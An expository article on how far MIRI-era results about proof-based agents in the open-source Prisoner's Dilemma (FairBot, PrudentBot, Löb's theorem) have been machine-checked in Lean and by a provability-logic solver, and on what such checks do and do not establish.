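# How much of MIRI's work on proof-based agents has been machine-checked

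## What are proof-based agents, and what does it take to machine-check a claim about them?

A proof-based agent is a program that chooses its action by searching for a formal proof about its opponent in a game, a successor it might build, or itself. Between about 2013 and 2017, researchers at and around the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit in Berkeley, California, published theorems about such agents, with proofs written for human readers. A proof assistant is software that accepts a theorem only when a small checking program has checked every step of its proof. In 2026, libraries of results about proof-based agents appeared in one such system, Lean. Judging what such a check is worth requires understanding some of the logic behind the agents and the assumptions on which the software relies.

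### Programs that read each other

In the one-shot Prisoner's Dilemma, two players each choose once, without communicating, to cooperate (C) or defect (D). In *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory*, Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues (2026) give each player 2 points for mutual cooperation and 0 for mutual defection. If only one player defects, the defector gets 3 and the cooperator gets −1. A player gets one point more by defecting, whatever the other does (3 rather than 2, or 0 rather than −1), so in standard game theory both defect and get 0.

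The game changes when the players are programs and each program receives the other's source code before it moves. Each person chooses which program to submit, and that choice can affect what the opponent's program does. In work from 2004, Moshe Tennenholtz studied "program equilibria", pairs of programs where neither side could gain by submitting a different one. Cooperation can be part of such an equilibrium. The oldest example, now known as CliqueBot, is a program that cooperates exactly when the opponent's source code is identical to its own. Howard and McAfee each found it in the 1980s, one as a program in BASIC and the other as a formula of recursion theory. Because their text differed, the two versions would have defected against each other.

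*Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (Barasz, Christiano and colleagues, 2014) looked for agents that respond to what an opponent does, regardless of how the opponent is written. Four agents matter most in later work. Peano Arithmetic (PA) is the standard axiomatic theory of the natural numbers, and PA+1 is PA plus the axiom that PA is consistent.

- CooperateBot plays C against every opponent.
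- DefectBot plays D against every opponent.
- FairBot plays C if PA proves that the opponent cooperates with FairBot, and D otherwise.
- PrudentBot plays C if PA proves that the opponent cooperates with PrudentBot and PA+1 proves that the opponent defects against DefectBot. Otherwise it plays D.

An agent is unexploitable if no opponent ever defects against it while it cooperates. FairBot is unexploitable, assuming everything PA proves is true, because it cooperates only when there is a proof that the opponent cooperates too. However, FairBot also cooperates with CooperateBot and gets 2, when defecting would have brought 3. PrudentBot's second condition is meant to make it defect against such opponents. CooperateBot fails this condition because it cooperates even with DefectBot.

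Whether one should defect against CooperateBot is debatable. LaVictoire, Fallenstein and colleagues defend defection with a deliberately silly example in *Program Equilibrium in the Prisoner's Dilemma via Löb's Theorem*, a workshop version of the same work. A person with a cold can be said to play a Prisoner's Dilemma with the virus, which "cooperates" by not mutating into something worse, yet nobody feels obliged to repay it by infecting friends.

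FairBot and PrudentBot as defined here put no limit on the length of the proofs they search for, so nobody could run them. LaVictoire and colleagues describe them as agents that consult an oracle, an imaginary device that reports whether a statement is provable. Formally, each agent is a formula with a blank for the opponent's code, and "X cooperates with Y" means the formula for X is true when the code of Y fills the blank. Bounded FairBot, a version of FairBot that could run, searches only for proofs of length at most k.

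### What arithmetic can express about its own proofs

PA has vocabulary only for numbers, addition, multiplication and order, so statements about programs and proofs have to be encoded as statements about numbers. Kurt Gödel assigned a number to every formula and every sequence of formulas, so that simple calculations on the numbers correspond to operations on the text.

One scheme, which Duclaux and colleagues use for their programs, encodes pairs of numbers with the pairing function ⟨x, y⟩ = (x + y)² + y. The pair (2, 3) becomes 25 + 3 = 28. To unpack 28, we find the largest square that does not exceed it, which is 25. Its root is x + y = 5 and the remainder is y = 3, so x = 2. Pairs can contain pairs, so a single number can encode a whole program or proof. Whether each line of a proof follows from earlier lines by the rules then becomes a question of arithmetic.

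PA therefore has a formula that holds of two numbers n and m exactly when n codes a valid PA proof of the sentence coded by m. For any sentence φ, □φ abbreviates the arithmetical sentence "some number codes a PA proof of φ". This is easy to confuse with "PA proves φ", which logicians write as PA ⊢ φ. As Levine (2026) explains in *Math for AI Safety*, PA ⊢ φ is a statement made about PA from outside it, while □φ is a sentence of PA and can appear as a line in a PA proof.

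Self-reference comes from the diagonal lemma. For every formula F(x) with one free variable, there is a sentence S such that PA proves S ↔ F(code of S). In effect, S means that S itself has the property F. The lemma also allows FairBot's definition to mention FairBot. Programmers get the same effect with a quine, a program that reconstructs its own source code.

Only a few facts about □ are needed for what follows. Hilbert and Bernays gave a first list in a textbook of 1939, and Martin Löb later reduced it to the three derivability conditions:

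- (D1) If PA ⊢ φ, then PA ⊢ □φ.
- (D2) PA ⊢ □(φ → ψ) → (□φ → □ψ).
- (D3) PA ⊢ □φ → □□φ.

The course notes *Logic, Computability, and Incompleteness* explain why each condition holds. For D1, any proof of φ is coded by a particular number, and PA can prove by calculation that this number codes a proof of φ. For D2, adding one line to a proof of φ → ψ followed by a proof of φ gives a proof of ψ, and PA can prove this in general. D3 is harder because it requires formalising the reasoning behind D1 inside PA. The notes say this takes "about a dozen pages of tedious tinkering" and refer the reader to George Boolos's 1993 textbook. Paper proofs routinely do the same, but in a proof assistant a citation cannot replace the proof.

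Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, which he announced in 1931, follows quickly. If ⊥ stands for a contradiction, the arithmetical sentence ¬□⊥ expresses the consistency of PA, and the theorem is that PA, if consistent, does not prove ¬□⊥. The diagonal lemma gives a sentence G such that PA ⊢ G ↔ ¬□G, and with the three conditions PA can derive □G → □⊥. If PA also proved ¬□⊥, it would prove ¬□G, therefore G, and therefore, by D1, □G. PA would then prove both ¬□G and □G, so it would be inconsistent.

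PrudentBot's definition uses PA+1 because PA cannot prove that FairBot defects against DefectBot. FairBot defects because its search finds no proof that DefectBot cooperates, and PA cannot prove that no such proof exists. An inconsistent theory proves everything, so if PA proved that even one sentence was unprovable in PA, it would prove its own consistency, which Gödel's theorem rules out. PA+1 has the consistency of PA as an axiom, so it can immediately prove that FairBot's search fails. Barasz and colleagues warn that PrudentBot could not cooperate with itself if it made both of its checks in the same theory.

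### Löb's theorem, line by line

Gödel's sentence G is equivalent to its own unprovability. In 1952 Leon Henkin asked about the opposite case, a sentence H such that PA ⊢ H ↔ □H. Is H provable? Nothing obvious decides it. If H is provable then it is true, and if it is unprovable then it is false, and both answers hang together. Löb settled the matter in 1955 with a more general theorem:

If PA ⊢ □φ → φ, then PA ⊢ φ.

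PA can prove the premise, "if φ is provable, then φ", only when it already proves φ, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Provability Logic* calls the trivial case. Yet anyone who trusts PA believes the premise for every φ.

The proof starts from the assumption that PA ⊢ □φ → φ. Applying the diagonal lemma to the formula "if x is provable, then φ" gives a sentence S that is provably equivalent to □S → φ. Every line in the middle column below is a theorem of PA.

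| Line | PA proves | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | S ↔ (□S → φ) | diagonal lemma |
| 2 | S → (□S → φ) | one half of line 1 |
| 3 | □(S → (□S → φ)) | line 2, D1 |
| 4 | □S → □(□S → φ) | line 3, D2 |
| 5 | □S → (□□S → □φ) | line 4, D2 |
| 6 | □S → □□S | D3 |
| 7 | □S → □φ | lines 5 and 6 |
| 8 | □φ → φ | the assumption |
| 9 | □S → φ | lines 7 and 8 |
| 10 | S | line 9 and the other half of line 1 |
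| 11 | □S | line 10, D1 |
| 12 | φ | lines 9 and 11 |

The course notes compare this with a familiar paradox about the sentence "if this sentence is true, then Santa Claus exists". If the sentence is true, then what it says holds, so Santa Claus exists. This reasoning proves the sentence itself, so the sentence is true and Santa Claus exists. The paradox doesn't arise in PA, because PA has no formula for truth. PA does have a formula for provability, and with "provable" in place of "true", the argument needs one extra premise, line 8, and becomes a theorem.

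Gödel's second incompleteness theorem is the special case of Löb's theorem in which φ is ⊥. The premise □⊥ → ⊥ is then ¬□⊥, which states that PA is consistent, so by Löb's theorem, if PA proves its own consistency, it also proves a contradiction.

### Why two FairBots cooperate

When FairBot plays a copy of itself, each copy cooperates only if there is a proof that the other cooperates. One might expect this to lead to an endless regress. Mutual defection would fit the definition as well as mutual cooperation would.

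Write FB for FairBot. By definition PA proves, for every opponent X, that [FB(X) = C] ↔ □[X(FB) = C]. With FB itself as the opponent this becomes

PA ⊢ [FB(FB) = C] ↔ □[FB(FB) = C],

which is exactly Henkin's situation. The right-to-left half is the premise of Löb's theorem, and so PA ⊢ [FB(FB) = C]. FairBot finds the proof and cooperates. Barasz and colleagues credit the result to Vladimir Slepnev, who had proved it in an unpublished draft.

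This short version relies on the two players being the same sentence, so Barasz and colleagues give a second proof for two FairBots that different people might have written. Let A be "the first cooperates with the second" and B be "the second cooperates with the first". From the definitions, PA proves □A → B and □B → A, and so it proves (□A ∧ □B) → (A ∧ B). A proof of a conjunction yields a proof of each half, so PA also proves □(A ∧ B) → (□A ∧ □B). Together these give □(A ∧ B) → (A ∧ B), and A ∧ B follows by Löb's theorem. Unlike CliqueBots, the two FairBots cooperate even if they differ in programming language, coding scheme or theory, provided that both theories contain a common core in which the argument can be carried out.

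The result is not evidence of goodwill, because Löb's theorem implies that the two programs take whichever action each tries to prove the other will take. If C and D are swapped throughout FairBot's definition, the agent defects when it proves that its opponent defects and cooperates otherwise. The same argument then proves that two copies of this agent defect, and Duclaux and colleagues confirm this for the version with a limit on proof length.

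### Four bodies of work

MIRI's researchers and their collaborators put Löb's theorem to use in some papers and ran up against it in others.

Barasz and colleagues claimed in 2014 that FairBot and PrudentBot each cooperate with themselves and with one another, that neither can be exploited, and that PrudentBot defects against CooperateBot. In a 2016 paper, published in the *Journal of Symbolic Logic* in 2019, Andrew Critch claimed that a version of Löb's theorem still holds when proofs have a length limit, so two copies of Bounded FairBot cooperate once the limit k is large enough. In *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI, and the Löbian Obstacle* (2013), Eliezer Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff claimed that an agent relying on a theory cannot directly justify trusting a successor that relies on the same theory, and they looked for "tiling" agents that could still approve successors built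 on their own design. In *Vingean Reflection* (2015), Benja Fallenstein and Nate Soares claimed that an agent building a more capable successor must reason about the successor's reliability without predicting its individual actions, and that toy models in formal logic can be used to study how to do this.

Cooperation and the Löbian obstacle both involve the implication □φ → φ. FairBot benefits because PA can prove this implication for one particular φ, the sentence that FairBot's own search makes true. An agent that wants to trust a successor's proofs needs to prove the implication for every φ that the successor might prove, which Löb's theorem prevents.

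### What a proof assistant checks

The proof that FairBot cooperates took a few lines, and a careful reader can follow it. But it relies on the coding of formulas, the diagonal lemma and the dozen-page proof of D3, which few readers of the 2014 paper will have worked through. Proof assistants are built to check such details. The best known are Lean, Agda, HOL4, Isabelle and Rocq.

A user writes a definition or a theorem in the system's formal language and then supplies a proof, written by hand or with the help of automated search procedures or a language model. The system translates the proof into its most primitive steps, and a small program called the kernel checks each one. *From Rules to Nash Equilibria* (2026), a Lean analysis of a competitive trading card game, explains that a statement is accepted only once its proof reduces to the primitive rules of inference. A fault in the search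 procedures can waste a user's time, but it cannot get a false step past a correct kernel. This is why Duclaux and colleagues could let language models write most of their 159,000 lines of Lean. They designed the definitions and the statements of the theorems themselves.

A Lean file can pass the check and still have a gap in its proofs. Lean has a placeholder, "sorry", for a missing proof. The file compiles with a warning, and other theorems can use the unproved one as if it were proved. A user can also declare a new axiom, and Lean will accept whatever follows from it, including false statements if the axiom is false. Both are easy to detect because a built-in command lists every axiom a theorem depends on and includes "sorry" in the list. Most Lean mathematics depends on three standard axioms: that propositions which imply each other are equal, that related elements become equal in a quotient,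 and a form of the axiom of choice. Duclaux and colleagues report only those three.

Some proofs also require trust in additional software. The card-game study proves its numerical claims with a Lean command that runs compiled code and accepts the answer, so those proofs depend on the Lean compiler, as well as the kernel, being free of errors.

An assumption can also sit in plain view, in the theorem's own statement. Here is FairBot's self-cooperation in Lean:

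```
theorem fairbot_self {Sentence : Type}
    (box : Sentence → Sentence)
    (imp : Sentence → Sentence → Sentence)
    (Provable : Sentence → Prop)
    (loeb : ∀ φ, Provable (imp (box φ) φ) → Provable φ)
    (fb : Sentence)
    (source : Provable (imp (box fb) fb)) :
    Provable fb :=
  loeb fb source
```

Everything in brackets is a hypothesis. The conclusion is "Provable fb", and the last line is the whole proof, which applies "loeb" to the other two items. The theorem contains no "sorry" and depends on no axioms. But it establishes very little, because Löb's theorem is one of the hypotheses and nothing ties "Sentence", "box" or "Provable" to arithmetic.

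The kernel checks that a proof proves its statement, but it can't check that a definition captures the intended concept. In an exercise in *Logic, Computability, and Incompleteness*, □φ means only "this number is the code of a sentence". All three derivability conditions hold because □φ is now provable for every φ, and Löb's theorem holds too. A FairBot built on this □ would cooperate whenever "my opponent cooperates" is a sentence. Since it always is, the agent would behave exactly like CooperateBot, and a proof assistant would still confirm that it cooperates with itself. Someone could find the problem by trying to prove the agent unexploitable or by reading the definition.

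A checked theorem's trusted base consists of the kernel, axioms and definitions that a reader has to accept before learning anything from the theorem. A good formalisation keeps this base small. Duclaux and colleagues list ten definitions, including the length of a proof, the formula for bounded provability and the relation that determines what a program plays. These depend on Foundation, a Lean library of mathematical logic. The library's entry in Lean's package index, Reservoir's *Foundation*, lists both of Gödel's incompleteness theorems among its results.

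### Four levels of checking

Claims about proof-based agents have different kinds of support, several of which have been called "verified." The table sets out four levels, with FairBot's self-cooperation as the example at each. One level involves GL, or Gödel–Löb logic, a small logic whose only special symbol is □. GL captures what PA can prove about its own provability. A GL solver is a program that computes the result of a match by evaluating GL formulas.

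| Level | What exists | FairBot against itself |
|---|---|---|
| Paper proof | An argument for human readers | The derivation from Löb's theorem given above |
| Solver output | An answer from a program that nobody has proved correct | A GL solver evaluates FairBot's defining formula and returns C for both players |
| Conditional formal proof | A theorem that a proof assistant accepts with a substantive step assumed | The Lean theorem above, with Löb's theorem as a hypothesis |
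| Full formal proof | A theorem that a proof assistant accepts with nothing assumed beyond its standard axioms | A Lean file that also defines PA and its coding, and derives the diagonal lemma, D1 to D3 and Löb's theorem |

The early papers already supplemented paper proofs with a computer check. Barasz and colleagues report that two of them wrote a program that also checked their results, and LaVictoire and colleagues describe it as a Haskell program that calculates how two agents will act. That puts those results at the level of solver output too. The check is evidence that the results are correct, because a mistake in a hand calculation and a bug in the program are unlikely to produce the same wrong answer. But the program starts from formulas that its authors typed in, and it doesn't check the theory that connects GL to arithmetic.

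The rows are only roughly in order of strength. A conditional formal proof can be weaker support than a good paper proof if the assumed step is where the difficulty lies, as it is in the nine lines of Lean above. An assumption can stand in for most of a proof, as it did in an early stage of the Lean library by Duclaux and colleagues. They first proved that Bounded FairBot cooperates with itself by assuming bounded inner necessitation, a version of D3 that keeps track of proof lengths. This took about 23,000 lines. Proving the assumption, which made the result a full formal proof, took another 96,000.

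### Three separate questions

Proof assistants check whether a proof is valid, and they do so very reliably when the proof is fully formal.

Human readers must judge whether the formal statement expresses what its author meant. Levine imagines a tool that delivers a correct formal proof of something weaker than the mathematician wanted. With proof-based agents, the danger is subtler than a bad definition of □, because one English description can fit agents that behave differently. A reply in the forum thread *Is there only one FairBot?* describes an agent that cooperates when PA proves that PA proves that the opponent cooperates, so its definition has two boxes where FairBot's has one. Löb's theorem shows that this agent cooperates with itself, and applying the soundness of PA twice shows that it is unexploitable, so one might well call it FairBot in casual speech.

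PrudentBot nevertheless cooperates with FairBot and defects against the two-box agent. Before it cooperates, PrudentBot needs a proof in PA+1 that its opponent defects against DefectBot. For the two-box agent, this means proving ¬□□⊥, which is equivalent to the consistency of PA+1. By Gödel's second theorem, PA+1 cannot prove this unless it is inconsistent. Someone who formalised the two-box agent instead of FairBot could still prove the results above about FairBot's self-play and safety, and would find the mistake only on reaching PrudentBot.

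No proof settles whether the model describes real agents. LaVictoire and colleagues concede that access to an opponent's source code "would be unusual even among artificial agents", and treat it as a limiting case to start from. Duclaux and colleagues point out that a deployed AI model may be open to queries while its weights stay hidden. Levine calls the FairBot theorem a proof of concept within the source-code model, which seems an appropriately limited claim.

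Barasz and colleagues asserted that, with the right parameters, all their theorems would hold for bounded agents, which have a limit on proof length, but they left the construction to the interested reader. A full formal proof now shows that two copies of Bounded FairBot cooperate for every k above some threshold. The proof does not compute the threshold, and Duclaux and colleagues describe the agents' proof search as finite in principle but impractical to run.

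## What did the provability-logic solver check about FairBot and PrudentBot?

The provability logic GL makes it possible to work out how FairBot plays without running its proof search. For agents of the right kind, GL turns a match into a few equations that can be solved in a handful of steps. Mihaly Barasz and Marcello Herreshoff, who co-wrote the 2014 paper on robust cooperation, built a Haskell program that does this. The program works out one match at a time, so it can't confirm the paper's many theorems about all opponents or all agents of some kind.

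### Modal agents and their rank

A GL formula contains variables, the constants ⊤ (true) and ⊥ (false), the ordinary logical connectives and □. Barasz and colleagues define a modal agent as one whose action is determined by such a formula. The variables stand for the opponent's actions against the agent and against a fixed list of simpler modal agents, and every variable must appear within the scope of a □. A modal agent can therefore respond to what PA proves about its opponent, but not to how the opponent's code is written.

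Let Q stand for "the opponent cooperates with this agent" and R for "the opponent cooperates with DefectBot".

| Agent | Cooperates exactly when | Rank |
|---|---|---|
| CooperateBot | ⊤ | 0 |
| DefectBot | ⊥ | 0 |
| FairBot | □Q | 0 |
| PrudentBot | □Q ∧ □(¬□⊥ → ¬R) | 1 |

PrudentBot's formula doesn't need a symbol for PA+1, because a proof in PA+1 is a proof in PA that may also use the premise ¬□⊥. "PA+1 proves ¬R" therefore becomes □(¬□⊥ → ¬R). Below, "the DefectBot test" refers to this half of the formula.

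An agent has rank 0 if its formula mentions no other agent. PrudentBot has rank 1 because its formula mentions DefectBot, which has rank 0. In general, the formula of an agent of rank k may mention only agents of rank below k, so two agents' definitions can't refer to each other. The wiki article *Modal combat* gives much the same definition, but also equates rank with the largest number of nested boxes. The two can differ, since the two-box variant of FairBot, □□Q, has rank 0.

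### Why every match has one outcome

Equations without boxes can have more than one solution, or none. If two agents each copy the other's action, mutual cooperation and mutual defection are both solutions. If one agent copies the other's action and the other does the opposite of the first's, there is no solution. Barasz and colleagues raise this problem for earlier work by van der Hoek, Witteveen and Wooldridge, who looked for stable solutions among strategies that depend directly on the opponent's output and often found several, or none.

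The boxes remove both difficulties. Suppose that a variable p occurs in a formula φ(p) only inside boxes. By the fixed-point theorem for GL, there is a formula ψ without p such that GL proves ψ ↔ φ(ψ), and GL proves any two such formulas equivalent. Three small cases show what the solutions look like:

- p ↔ □p has the solution ⊤. This is Henkin's sentence, and also FairBot against itself.
- p ↔ ¬□p has the solution ¬□⊥. This is Gödel's sentence, which turns out to be equivalent to the consistency of PA.
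- p ↔ □¬p has the solution □⊥.

*A primer on provability logic*, a forum post written to accompany this line of work, adds that a computer program can find ψ from φ and that the theorem extends to several equations at once. Uniqueness also covers solutions written in the language of arithmetic, which connects GL to the agents. The real sentence "FairBot cooperates with FairBot" is an enormous arithmetical formula whose details depend on how its writer coded it. Since it satisfies the same equation as ⊤, PA proves the two equivalent regardless of those details.

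To solve a match between two modal agents X and Y, one first solves the side matches that their formulas mention, which involve agents of lower rank, and then substitutes those solutions into the equations for the main match. Barasz and colleagues prove that this always produces a formula with no variables that is provably equivalent in PA to "X cooperates with Y".

### The theorems of the 2014 paper

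The best-known theorems are the ones about how FairBot and PrudentBot play. The others are about modal agents in general.

One of them allows an agent's formula to mention the agent's own action as well as its opponent's. This adds nothing new, because the fixed-point theorem can eliminate the extra variable. For example, the forum post *Payorian cooperation is easy with Kripke frames* proposed a "Payorian FairBot", named after James Payor, that cooperates when PA proves "if PA proves that I cooperate, then my opponent cooperates". With P for "the agent cooperates" and Q for "its opponent cooperates", the definition is P ↔ □(□P → Q). This agent is equivalent to FairBot, although reasoning about it seemed much simpler. If P holds, then □P and □□P hold too by the third derivability condition, because P is equivalent to a boxed sentence. Together with □(□P → Q), □□P gives □Q. Conversely, □Q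 gives □(□P → Q), which is equivalent to P. So P ↔ □Q, which is FairBot's definition. A follow-up post in July 2026 acknowledged the equivalence in its title.

Another theorem is that a modal agent treats two agents alike if PA proves that they act alike against every opponent. CliqueBot is not a modal agent, because it cooperates with an exact copy of itself but defects against a copy whose code is written differently.

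The paper calls one more theorem surprising. If PA proves that a rank-0 agent cooperates with FairBot, then PA also proves that it cooperates with CooperateBot. To see why, let φ be the agent's formula, so that its action against CooperateBot is φ(⊤). FairBot cooperates with the agent exactly when PA proves that the agent cooperates with FairBot. PA proves this by assumption, so FairBot's cooperation is also provable. Against FairBot, φ therefore receives an input equivalent to ⊤ and returns the same answer as against CooperateBot. This means no rank-0 agent can do as PrudentBot does and provably cooperate with FairBot while defecting against CooperateBot, which explains why PrudentBot's definition mentions DefectBot.

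### Solving a match world by world

Barasz and colleagues say their program's method is based on Kripke semantics, which gives modal formulas truth values at "possible worlds". For GL formulas without variables, a sequence of worlds numbered 0, 1, 2 and so on is enough. □φ holds at a world if φ holds at every lower world.

No world lies below world 0, so every boxed formula holds there, even □⊥. World 0 therefore represents a situation in which PA is inconsistent and proves everything. At world 1, PA is consistent but proves its own inconsistency. All the axioms of PA+n hold from world n upwards, where PA+2 adds to PA+1 the axiom that PA+1 is consistent, and so on. If all these theories really are consistent, the true outcome of a match is the one that holds at every sufficiently high world.

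This gives a simple procedure:

1. Write an equation for each player's action, and for each side match that the equations mention.
2. At world 0, count every boxed formula as true and work out the actions.
3. At the next world, keep a boxed formula true only if it was true at the world just finished and its contents held there too. Work out the actions again.
4. Stop when all the boxed formulas have the same values at two successive worlds. The actions there are the outcome.

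A boxed formula can switch from true to false but never back, so a match with ten boxed formulas settles by world 10 at the latest. This also explains why the calculation is fast. According to the primer, deciding whether GL proves an arbitrary formula is PSPACE-complete, which puts it among the hardest problems a computer can solve with a moderate amount of memory. But the equations of a match leave no variables free, so a single line of worlds is enough.

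The table lists the first-named player's action, then the second's. "Weak PrudentBot" is PrudentBot with PA instead of PA+1 in its DefectBot test.

| Match | World 0 | World 1 | World 2 | World 3 onwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FairBot, FairBot | C, C | C, C | C, C | C, C |
| FairBot, DefectBot | C, D | D, D | D, D | D, D |
| PrudentBot, FairBot | C, C | C, C | C, C | C, C |
| PrudentBot, PrudentBot | C, C | C, C | C, C | C, C |
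| PrudentBot, DefectBot | C, D | D, D | D, D | D, D |
| PrudentBot, CooperateBot | C, C | C, C | D, C | D, C |
| Weak PrudentBot, FairBot | C, C | D, C | D, D | D, D |
| Weak PrudentBot, itself | C, C | D, D | D, D | D, D |

FairBot against itself is the easiest case. Each player cooperates at a world if the other cooperated at all lower worlds. World 0 has no lower worlds, so both cooperate there, and therefore at every higher world.

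For PrudentBot against FairBot, the solver first computes FairBot's action against DefectBot. That action is □⊥, which is C at world 0 and D at every later world. PrudentBot's DefectBot test then becomes □(¬□⊥ → ¬□⊥), which holds at every world because the formula inside the box is a tautology. The only remaining condition is that FairBot provably cooperates with PrudentBot, so the match proceeds like FairBot against itself.

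Against CooperateBot, Q and R are both ⊤. PrudentBot's formula simplifies to □(¬□⊥ → ⊥), which is equivalent to □□⊥. This holds at worlds 0 and 1 and fails from world 2 onward. A program that checked only the players' actions would wrongly report cooperation, because both players play C at worlds 0 and 1. The program also has to track the boxed formulas, because □⊥ changes between those two worlds.

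The world at which an action settles also shows which theory can prove it. PA proves an outcome that holds at every world, and PA+n proves an outcome that holds from world n onwards. According to the table, PA proves that FairBot cooperates with itself, PA+1 proves that PrudentBot defects against DefectBot, and PA+2 proves that PrudentBot defects against CooperateBot. Barasz and colleagues derived the same three results by hand, so the two methods agree on which theory proves each action as well as on the action itself.

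The calculation for PrudentBot against FairBot fits in ten lines of Python. The function `all` returns true for an empty list, so world 0 needs no special case.

```
prudent, fair, test = [], [], []    # values at worlds 0, 1, 2, ...
for world in range(6):
    inconsistent = (world == 0)     # PA proves a contradiction
    fair_vs_defect = inconsistent   # FairBot cooperates with DefectBot
    p = all(fair) and all(test)     # PrudentBot's two conditions
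    f = all(prudent)                # FairBot's one condition
    t = inconsistent or not fair_vs_defect
    prudent.append(p); fair.append(f); test.append(t)
print(prudent, fair)
```

Replacing the line for `t` with `t = not fair_vs_defect` gives Weak PrudentBot.

### Why PrudentBot needs PA+1

Weak PrudentBot and FairBot fail to cooperate because of world 0, where PA is inconsistent and proves that DefectBot cooperates, so FairBot cooperates with DefectBot. Weak PrudentBot's test requires FairBot to defect against DefectBot at every lower world. The test therefore fails from world 1 onward, so Weak PrudentBot defects from world 1 and FairBot defects from world 2. With PA+1, the premise ¬□⊥ excludes world 0 from the test, which then passes because FairBot defects against DefectBot from world 1 onward.

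Barasz and colleagues remark only that Weak PrudentBot could not cooperate with itself, but it defects against every modal agent. At world 0 every boxed formula is true, so a modal agent plays the same action there against every opponent. Weak PrudentBot could cooperate with a modal opponent at a later world only if that opponent both cooperated with it and defected against DefectBot at world 0, which no modal agent does.

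This is easy to overlook when designing an agent. In the comments on *Payorian cooperation is easy with Kripke frames*, the post's author proposed a PrudentBot that would not need DefectBot. It cooperates if PA proves two things: that the opponent cooperates if PA proves the agent cooperates, and that the opponent defects if PA proves the agent defects. The author later played the Payorian FairBot against DefectBot and was surprised that proving FairBot's defection needed a consistency assumption. The author concluded that the same problem seemed fatal to the proposed PrudentBot. This diagnosis is correct. PA proves everything in world 0, so the opponent would have to both cooperate and defect there to satisfy the two conditionals. The agent's condition therefore fails from world 1 onward, and it defects against everyone.

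Barasz and colleagues point out that replacing PA+1 with a much higher PA+n in the DefectBot test would let PrudentBot cooperate with more agents without making it less safe. For example, the agent □□Q's action against DefectBot is □□⊥, which is C at worlds 0 and 1. Ordinary PrudentBot ignores only world 0, but a PrudentBot that used PA+2 would ignore both worlds, and it and □□Q would cooperate with each other. It would still defect against CooperateBot, though only from world 3.

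### The Haskell program and its record

Barasz and Herreshoff's program first appeared in the public repository klao/provability. In the workshop version of the paper, LaVictoire and colleagues refer to a copy under MIRI's account.

The 2014 paper's statement that the program checked "the results of this paper" is too broad if it means all the theorems, because the program could not compute statements about every modal agent, such as the theorem on rank-0 agents. *A primer on provability logic* says more carefully that the program was fast enough to verify "the examples in the paper", which are matches such as PrudentBot against FairBot.

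The program confirmed what its developers already knew and also helped them find PrudentBot. Their earlier agent, Masquerade, met most of their requirements but failed to cooperate with the original FairBot, and they found nothing better until they could test candidates with the program. PrudentBot therefore had a computed answer as well as a written proof from the start, although the same small group produced the definitions, the proof and the program.

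The program also helped two researchers find a mistake in their own proof. In 2015 they extended the program to a provability-based version of updateless decision theory, a proposed rule for how an agent should choose its actions. They tried it on a version of Newcomb's problem in which a predictor puts a million dollars in a box only if PA proves that the agent will take that box alone. The program's result was that the agent takes whatever action its programmer set as the default, which contradicted the answer they had "proved" on a whiteboard. They found the mistake in their proof, and then proved by hand that the program was right. However, they had written the extension quickly, so they did not guarantee that it was correct and asked others to check the code.

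That episode is good evidence that the method catches human errors, but weaker evidence that the program is correct, because a bug could still affect other matches. This risk hardly matters for FairBot and PrudentBot, since a second implementation takes minutes to write and a patient reader can work out every row of the table by hand.

A more demanding cross-check would use a general prover for GL. The proof assistant HOL Light has a GL library that includes a decision procedure. For two FairBots, the formula to prove is

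⊡(p ↔ □q) ∧ ⊡(q ↔ □p) → (p ∧ q),

where ⊡φ abbreviates φ ∧ □φ. It expresses that if the two definitions hold, and provably hold, then both agents cooperate. A match that ends in defection usually needs a consistency premise as well, such as ¬□⊥. Proofs of this kind would put the individual matches on firmer ground than any Haskell or Python program can, but they would still cover only one match each.

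### Claims about every opponent

Unexploitability is a claim about every possible opponent, and most opponents are not modal agents. A solver cannot represent CliqueBot, for example. The short proof on paper covers every opponent and relies on the soundness of PA.

Running an agent against any number of modal agents in the solver can fail to reveal that it is exploitable. Barasz and colleagues define one such agent, JustBot, which cooperates with an opponent if PA proves that the opponent cooperates with FairBot, rather than with JustBot itself. FairBot cooperates under exactly the same condition, so the two agents act alike against everyone. Modal agents respond only to behaviour, so they treat JustBot and FairBot alike, and none of them can exploit JustBot. But a program that recognises FairBot's source code, cooperates with it and defects against everything else does exploit JustBot.

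A FairBot's safety depends on the soundness of its theory as well as the form of its definition. Barasz and colleagues mention two FairBots whose theories contradict each other, one using PA+1 and the other using PA plus the axiom that PA is inconsistent. They still cooperate with each other, and the world-by-world method confirms this with C at every world. But the second FairBot is not safe, because its formula, □(□⊥ → Q), depends only on what the opponent does at world 0. An opponent that cooperates exactly when PA is inconsistent plays C at world 0 and D at every later world, and this FairBot cooperates with it at every world.

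Some general claims reduce to a finite number of cases. A reply in the forum thread *Is there only one FairBot?*, worked out with the help of the language model Claude, classifies all rank-0 agents without nested boxes. Such an agent can depend only on □Q, □¬Q and □⊥. If PA is inconsistent, all three hold. If PA is consistent, it may prove that the opponent cooperates, prove that the opponent defects, or prove neither. An agent chooses C or D in each of these four situations, so there are sixteen agents. An unexploitable agent must defect when a consistent PA proves that the opponent defects and when it proves neither, which leaves four agents. Of these, only FairBot cooperates with itself. This case analysis answers the thread's question for simple formulas. A solver could check how the last four agents play against themselves, but it could not supply the reason for discarding the other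 twelve.

The 2014 paper also makes a general claim without a full proof. The claim concerns WaitFairBot_K, a family of agents that play D against everyone at worlds 0 to K and only then begin to behave somewhat like FairBot. Barasz and colleagues assert that any modal agent that defects against DefectBot will not reach mutual cooperation with WaitFairBot_K once K is large enough. The idea is that the agent has already settled on defection by the time WaitFairBot_K becomes willing to cooperate. They left the proof out because it "ballooned", but a footnote outlines an approach. A solver can confirm the claim for one agent and one K at a time. For instance, FairBot and WaitFairBot_1 end in mutual defection. Proving the claim for every such agent and every large enough K requires the induction described in the footnote.

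### What the solver takes for granted

Even for a single match, the answer C or D depends on the unchecked link between GL and arithmetic, and on the worlds correctly representing what GL proves. Barasz and colleagues call the relevant fact about lines of worlds a folk theorem. It is well established, but Bilotta, Maggesi and Perini Brogi (2025) single out GL as a notorious exception to the uniform method logicians use to connect many modal logics to their possible worlds, so GL needs its own argument. None of this is in serious doubt, but agreement between solvers would not check the assumptions they share.

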